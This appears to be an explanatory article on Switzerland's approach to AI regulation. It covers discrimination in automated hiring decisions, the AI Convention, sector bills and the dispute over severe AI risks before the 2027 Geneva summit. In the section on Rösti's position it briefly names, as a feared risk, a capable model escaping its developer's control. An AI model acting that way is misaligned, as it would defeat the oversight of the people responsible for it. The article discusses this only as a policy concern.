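This history helps the government's case in one respect, because if the gap has little to do with AI, an AI law is the wrong place to close it. The Federal Office of Justice wrote that the law should in principle treat discrimination the same whether or not software causes it, and that any general strengthening of the ban on discrimination would also help against discrimination by AI. AlgorithmWatch CH, which prefers technology-neutral rules, could accept this, but it complains that the government has not strengthened the general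 ban either.

AI also makes the old gap more serious. The office expects it to worsen and speed up existing problems and give them a collective dimension. A biased program can sort applications for many companies, so it can affect more applicants than a prejudiced recruiter at a single company. Its bias is also harder to see. The office cites a recruitment program developed at Amazon, which learned from ten years of hiring decisions and systematically marked down women's CVs. Leaving out the applicant's sex did not help, because the program could infer it from other details.

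The office acknowledged that a well-designed system can also reveal unequal treatment and correct human errors. But somebody has to test the system to find out whether it does. The office considered legislation on transparency and impact assessments necessary whatever parliament decides about the general ban on discrimination, partly because bias is difficult to detect and prove.

The clearest gap concerns decisions that software prepares and a person confirms. The Data Protection Act requires companies and federal bodies to inform people about fully automated decisions that have legal consequences for them or affect them considerably. Those affected can then comment, ask for a human review and request information about the logic behind the decision. None of these rights applies when a human makes the final decision, even if they rely heavily on the software's recommendation.

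Courts could narrow this gap without new legislation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The Swiss office wanted to monitor the ruling's effects but did not assume that Swiss courts would adopt it. The AI Convention is clearer, since its article on legal remedies also covers decisions that rest substantially on AI.

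A survey of large Swiss companies in 2018, repeated in 2020, suggests that the problem is more than theoretical. About two thirds used digital tools to manage staff, and 39% named recruitment as a purpose. The figures are old, some of the tools may not count as AI, and the survey did not measure how often they discriminated. The accompanying research also found that some employers stopped introducing such systems because the systems did not comply with data protection principles. This supports the business side's case, because it shows that existing law restrains companies, at least those that check whether they comply.

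### Example: a CV-screening tool rejects an applicant

A 55-year-old man applies for a job. The employer's software gives him a low score because it was trained on past hiring decisions that favored applicants with shorter careers. This can happen even without his date of birth, since 30 years of work experience on a CV shows that he is about 45 or older.

Suppose first that the employer is a federal office. If the software rejects him without human involvement, the office must tell him so and label the decision as automated. He can have a person review the decision and can ask about the logic behind it. The applicant loses these rights if an official looks at the ranking and signs the rejection, though he can still ask which data the office holds about him. The constitution protects him from age discrimination by the state. Authorities must also give reasons for their formal decisions and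 let those affected see the file, so he is better off if the office issues the rejection as a formal decision. For compensation, he would have to use the rules on state liability, which apply whether or not an office uses AI.

At a private firm, the man has the same right to learn about a fully automated rejection, unless he expressly consented to the procedure. Many scholars doubt that job applicants give such consent voluntarily. He cannot invoke the constitutional ban directly against the firm, and no Swiss statute generally forbids private employers to reject people because of their age. He could claim that the firm violated his personality rights and demand compensation, but he would have to prove that his age was the reason, probably without knowing how the software works.

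A woman who suspects that the software scored her lower because of her sex has a stronger case against either employer. The Gender Equality Act, which also covers indirect discrimination, lets her demand written reasons and claim compensation of up to three months' salary. But the act eases the burden of proof only for matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal, not for hiring.

The table shows what could change for the 55-year-old. The first two rows follow OFCOM's outline of the two versions of ratification, and many details in that outline are only possibilities. The last row assumes a Swiss law with the same duties as the AI Act, because the Act itself does not cover purely Swiss hiring.

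| Rules | Federal office | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum implementation | He might find the software in a public register and learn that it influenced the decision. The office would have to assess its risks. | He might learn that the software influenced the decision. The firm would have to assess risks only if it belonged to the limited circle of companies covered. His claim for age discrimination would remain weak. |
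| More extensive implementation | The same, with more detailed assessments that an authority might have to confirm. | The firm might have to register the software and assess its risks, and an authority could issue orders or penalties. He could gain a clear claim if parliament added protection from private discrimination. |
| Swiss law on the model of the AI Act | The provider would have to check the training data for bias. The office would have to tell him about the software, and he could demand an explanation and complain to an authority. | The same duties and rights. His claim to compensation would still depend on discrimination law. |

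Ratifying the convention would not by itself forbid the private firm to prefer younger applicants. According to the Federal Office of Justice, the convention covers relations between private parties only where fundamental rights already have an effect between them, or where the law later recognises such an effect. It does not widen the protection these rights give. Under any of the options, parliament would therefore have to decide separately to extend the ban on discrimination to companies.

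A copy of the AI Act would not meet that demand either. It would mainly help the applicant find out what happened, by giving him a right to an explanation, but his claim for age discrimination would still be as weak as before. AlgorithmWatch CH is therefore consistent in asking for stronger discrimination law, not just the EU's rules.

The government could close the gap on partly automated decisions much more easily by extending the duty to inform in the Data Protection Act, where it already accepts rules for all sectors. This amendment would also fit economiesuisse's demand for selective changes to existing laws, and the federation itself says the public must be able to trust AI. Companies have stronger grounds to object to compulsory impact assessments, which would cost them more than a notice to applicants. The Federal Office of Justice noted that Switzerland could limit such assessments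 in the private sector to certain providers of essential services, as the AI Act does. Under that limit, the firm that rejected the 55-year-old might never have to test its software for bias.

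## What has been delivered since, and the new dispute over severe risks

On 28 October 2026, twenty months after its decision, the Federal Council took note of the first results. OFCOM had finished a report on measures in individual sectors and a guide to voluntary AI codes. The draft law was still unpublished, and the consultation on it will not open until spring 2027.

### The two strands of work

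The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the law's rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). OFCOM gave no reason for the new consultation date. The delay of a few months is small for a law of this size, but it also holds up other proposals, because the Federal Council has used the coming draft as a reason to put off decisions on them. For example, the government had pointed to the consultation, then planned for the end of 2026, before the National Council rejected Raphaël Mahaim's deepfake motion in May 2025, according to datenrecht.ch.

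The delay does not breach the convention, which is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and by October 2026 it had only one, which was not from a member. Swiss ratification would help bring it into force, but parliament has to approve it first.

OFCOM coordinates the non-binding measures with the departments of justice, foreign affairs and economic affairs. These measures include industry dialogues, guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments. The plan for them was also due by the end of 2026, and in late October OFCOM still described it as an aim.

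The best argument for non-binding measures is speed. In February 2026 communications minister Albert Rösti discussed them with an advisory board from politics, business, academia and civil society. The participants broadly welcomed the combination of law and voluntary measures, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Since laws usually take several years, they thought it sensible to start with measures that can begin soon. The media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves. Rösti said everyone should have room to innovate, but the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer. So far the speed advantage has been modest, since OFCOM took twenty months to publish a guide.

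### The sector report and the guide

OFCOM surveyed all federal agencies for its report on sector measures, which lists current and planned rules in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The government wanted to know where authorities work with AI and where risks exist, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The list can help drafters notice when several offices are about to regulate the same problem, but the planned measures offer no protection until they take effect.

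The guide is a toolkit for associations and companies that want to write their own AI codes. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for drawing up a code.

An association of recruitment firms could use the guide to draft a promise that its members will tell applicants when software has ranked them. This would help the 55-year-old applicant whose rejection a human signs, because the law does not yet require firms to tell him. But firms outside the association would owe him nothing, and if a member broke the promise, he would not have the rights that a statute could give him. OFCOM had concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not satisfy the convention, so the guide can supplement the draft law but not replace it.

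### The platform bill

Two other bills show how the sector method works. One concerns very large communication platforms and search engines. In April 2023 the government was already planning to regulate them, and it opened the consultation in October 2025.

The results came out a year later. Of 202 assessments, 136 were positive, 53 negative and 13 neutral, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, since updated). Twenty-two of the 26 cantons welcomed the bill. Google and Meta rejected it, as did three parties on the right: the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the Liberals (FDP) and the small Federal Democratic Union (EDU). Rösti, whose department prepared the bill, belongs to the SVP.

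In October 2026 the Federal Council decided to keep the bill and extend it in three ways:

- The law will expressly cover AI search engines.
- Users will be able to report any content they suspect is illegal, not just certain categories such as hate speech.
- Very large platforms and search engines will have to analyse the risks their services create for minors, and reduce them.

On coverage, this is a success for the sector method, because the government could add AI to a bill already under way without waiting for the AI law. The new duty to assess risks also resembles what AlgorithmWatch CH wants from providers of large generative systems, although the duty only concerns minors. But the extension has limits. The government named AI search engines, although some reports speak of "AI platforms", so whether the bill covers a chatbot that only sometimes searches the web will depend on its definitions.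 *Plattformregulierung* (2026), a commentary in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, argued that the government was stopping halfway and should be stricter.

Progress has been slow. The Federal Council intends to send the bill to parliament in summer 2027, more than four years after it began planning. Parliament must then debate it, and opponents can try to force a popular vote.

The platform bill also gives a rough idea of when the AI law might arrive. It will have taken at least 20 months from the opening of the consultation to the dispatch. At that pace, the AI law would reach parliament around the end of 2028 and would be unlikely to take effect before 2030, later than critics predicted in 2025. This estimate rests on a single bill. A less contested bill could move faster, but the AI law covers more subjects and affects more companies.

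### The media copyright bill

In June 2025 the Federal Council presented a bill that would make large technology companies pay for journalistic content. Both chambers of parliament have since sent it back because they want it to take AI into account, according to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025). The government now has to examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism.

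The difference matters to publishers because a traditional search engine shows a headline and a link, which some readers click, while an AI search engine can summarise the article so well that nobody needs to visit the newspaper's site. A law written for traditional search engines might not cover AI summaries.

This case counts against the government's method. Only four months earlier, the Federal Council had decided that sector laws should deal with AI wherever possible. It then presented a sector bill that parliament thought did too little about AI. Parliament noticed the problem before the law took effect, but correcting it takes time.

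The two bills also overlap. An AI search engine could fall under the platform law for its users' rights, copyright law for payments to publishers, and the future AI law for transparency. Many federal agencies had warned OFCOM about this kind of overlap. The government can fairly reply that these are three different problems and that even the AI Act leaves payment for journalism to other laws, but someone still has to make the definitions consistent.

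Parliament has also become less willing to wait on deepfakes. In June 2026, thirteen months after it rejected Mahaim's motion, the National Council called for a law that would make AI providers stop their models from generating sexualised deepfakes at will, and for a body to test the models. This was not a full reversal, because Mahaim's motion concerned deepfakes in the public sphere generally. Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the EU was further ahead. The EU's ban on such systems already applies, while Switzerland is still discussing whether to write one.

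### Rösti's position and the Geneva summit

The newer dispute is about severe risks from the most capable AI models. People who worry about these risks fear, for example, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape its developer's control. The subject has become urgent in Bern because Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

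Rösti set out his position in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as states, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Two days later he said that international governance was positive if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

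Other governments wanted more. At the same conference, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, called for a binding international framework, with particular attention to children. The Austrian government press release *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (APA-OTS, 2026) cites the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose main warning was that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

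Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that in early October National Council members from all parliamentary groups asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. The concern therefore extends to the right, including Rösti's own party. A few days later, 30 members of both chambers founded a parliamentary group on AI with the summit and the consultation in mind, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

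### The De Ventura motion

Linda De Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, has made the most specific demand. Her motion, "International rules for severe AI risks", would oblige the Federal Council to use the summit to pursue an international process towards a legally binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from particularly capable AI. Fourteen other members signed the motion.

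The Federal Council opposes the motion but shares some of its concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Rösti's statements in July suggest that the government wants minimal rules, so it may agree that severe risks need international attention but object to committing to the most ambitious binding treaty possible.

The cross-party call does not prove that parliament would pass the motion. Members can support a discussion of global risks more easily than a treaty, and 15 signatures are few in a chamber of 200. However, members who did not sign may still vote for the motion.

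### Why Swiss law and the convention do little about these risks

A sector law applies when someone uses AI in a particular field. Transport law can regulate an AI system that steers a car, and health law can regulate one that reads X-rays. But a general-purpose model does not belong to any sector until someone uses it for a particular purpose, and its most dangerous abilities may matter in several fields at once or only in fields that no office supervises. If a model can help design a pathogen, for example, rules for hospitals would apply too late to prevent its creation.

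*Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, published by the law firm Wenger Vieli soon after the decision, similarly says that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks, which could seriously harm a society or an economy as a whole. It adds that the Federal Council's approach leaves room for rules similar to the EU's, including bans.

The AI Convention does not fill this gap either. Homburger points out that it regulates only those aspects of AI that affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A catastrophe would violate human rights, so the convention is relevant, and its duty to assess risks could cover some dangerous uses. But it does not limit what a model may be able to do or require testing for dangerous abilities. Its research exemption also covers most of the stage at which a developer would first discover such abilities.

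The AI Act goes further by setting stricter requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. This is the one area where a Swiss copy of the act would have covered a risk that the chosen approach largely leaves out. The practical gain might still have been small, because the leading developers are outside Switzerland and those that offer their models in the EU already have to meet its requirements. Swiss users therefore get some benefit without a Swiss law.

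### The government's answer

The best defence of the government's approach is that no Swiss law, general or sectoral, can control how an American or Chinese company develops a model. Severe risks therefore need international rules, and Switzerland can do more about these risks by hosting the summit than by passing a domestic AI act.

But this defence makes the content of the international rules more important. If domestic law cannot deal with severe risks and international rules should be minimal, it is unclear what would deal with those risks. That depends on what Rösti means by "minimal". He could mean a treaty that is narrow in scope, with strict duties for the developers of a few very capable models and no rules for anyone else. Such a treaty would be compatible with much of De Ventura's motion and would exempt almost all Swiss companies. If he means that the duties themselves should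 be weak or voluntary, his position is incompatible with the motion.

One practical argument for caution is that a treaty would achieve little without the countries where the leading developers are based, and a host that insists on binding rules could make some of those countries less willing to cooperate. The motion partly avoids this problem, because it asks for a process that leads to a treaty and does not require states to agree on one in Geneva.

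In August, the Federal Council set out the broad outline of the 2027 AI summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Rösti expects the summit to succeed despite a rather small budget. But Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, warned in a *Parldigi direkt* column of 25 November (Andrey, 2026) that it must not end with just a nice group photo, since AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months.

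De Ventura's motion can still pass despite the government's opposition, because parliament decides on it. But it would bind the Federal Council at the summit only if both chambers passed it before 21 June 2027.
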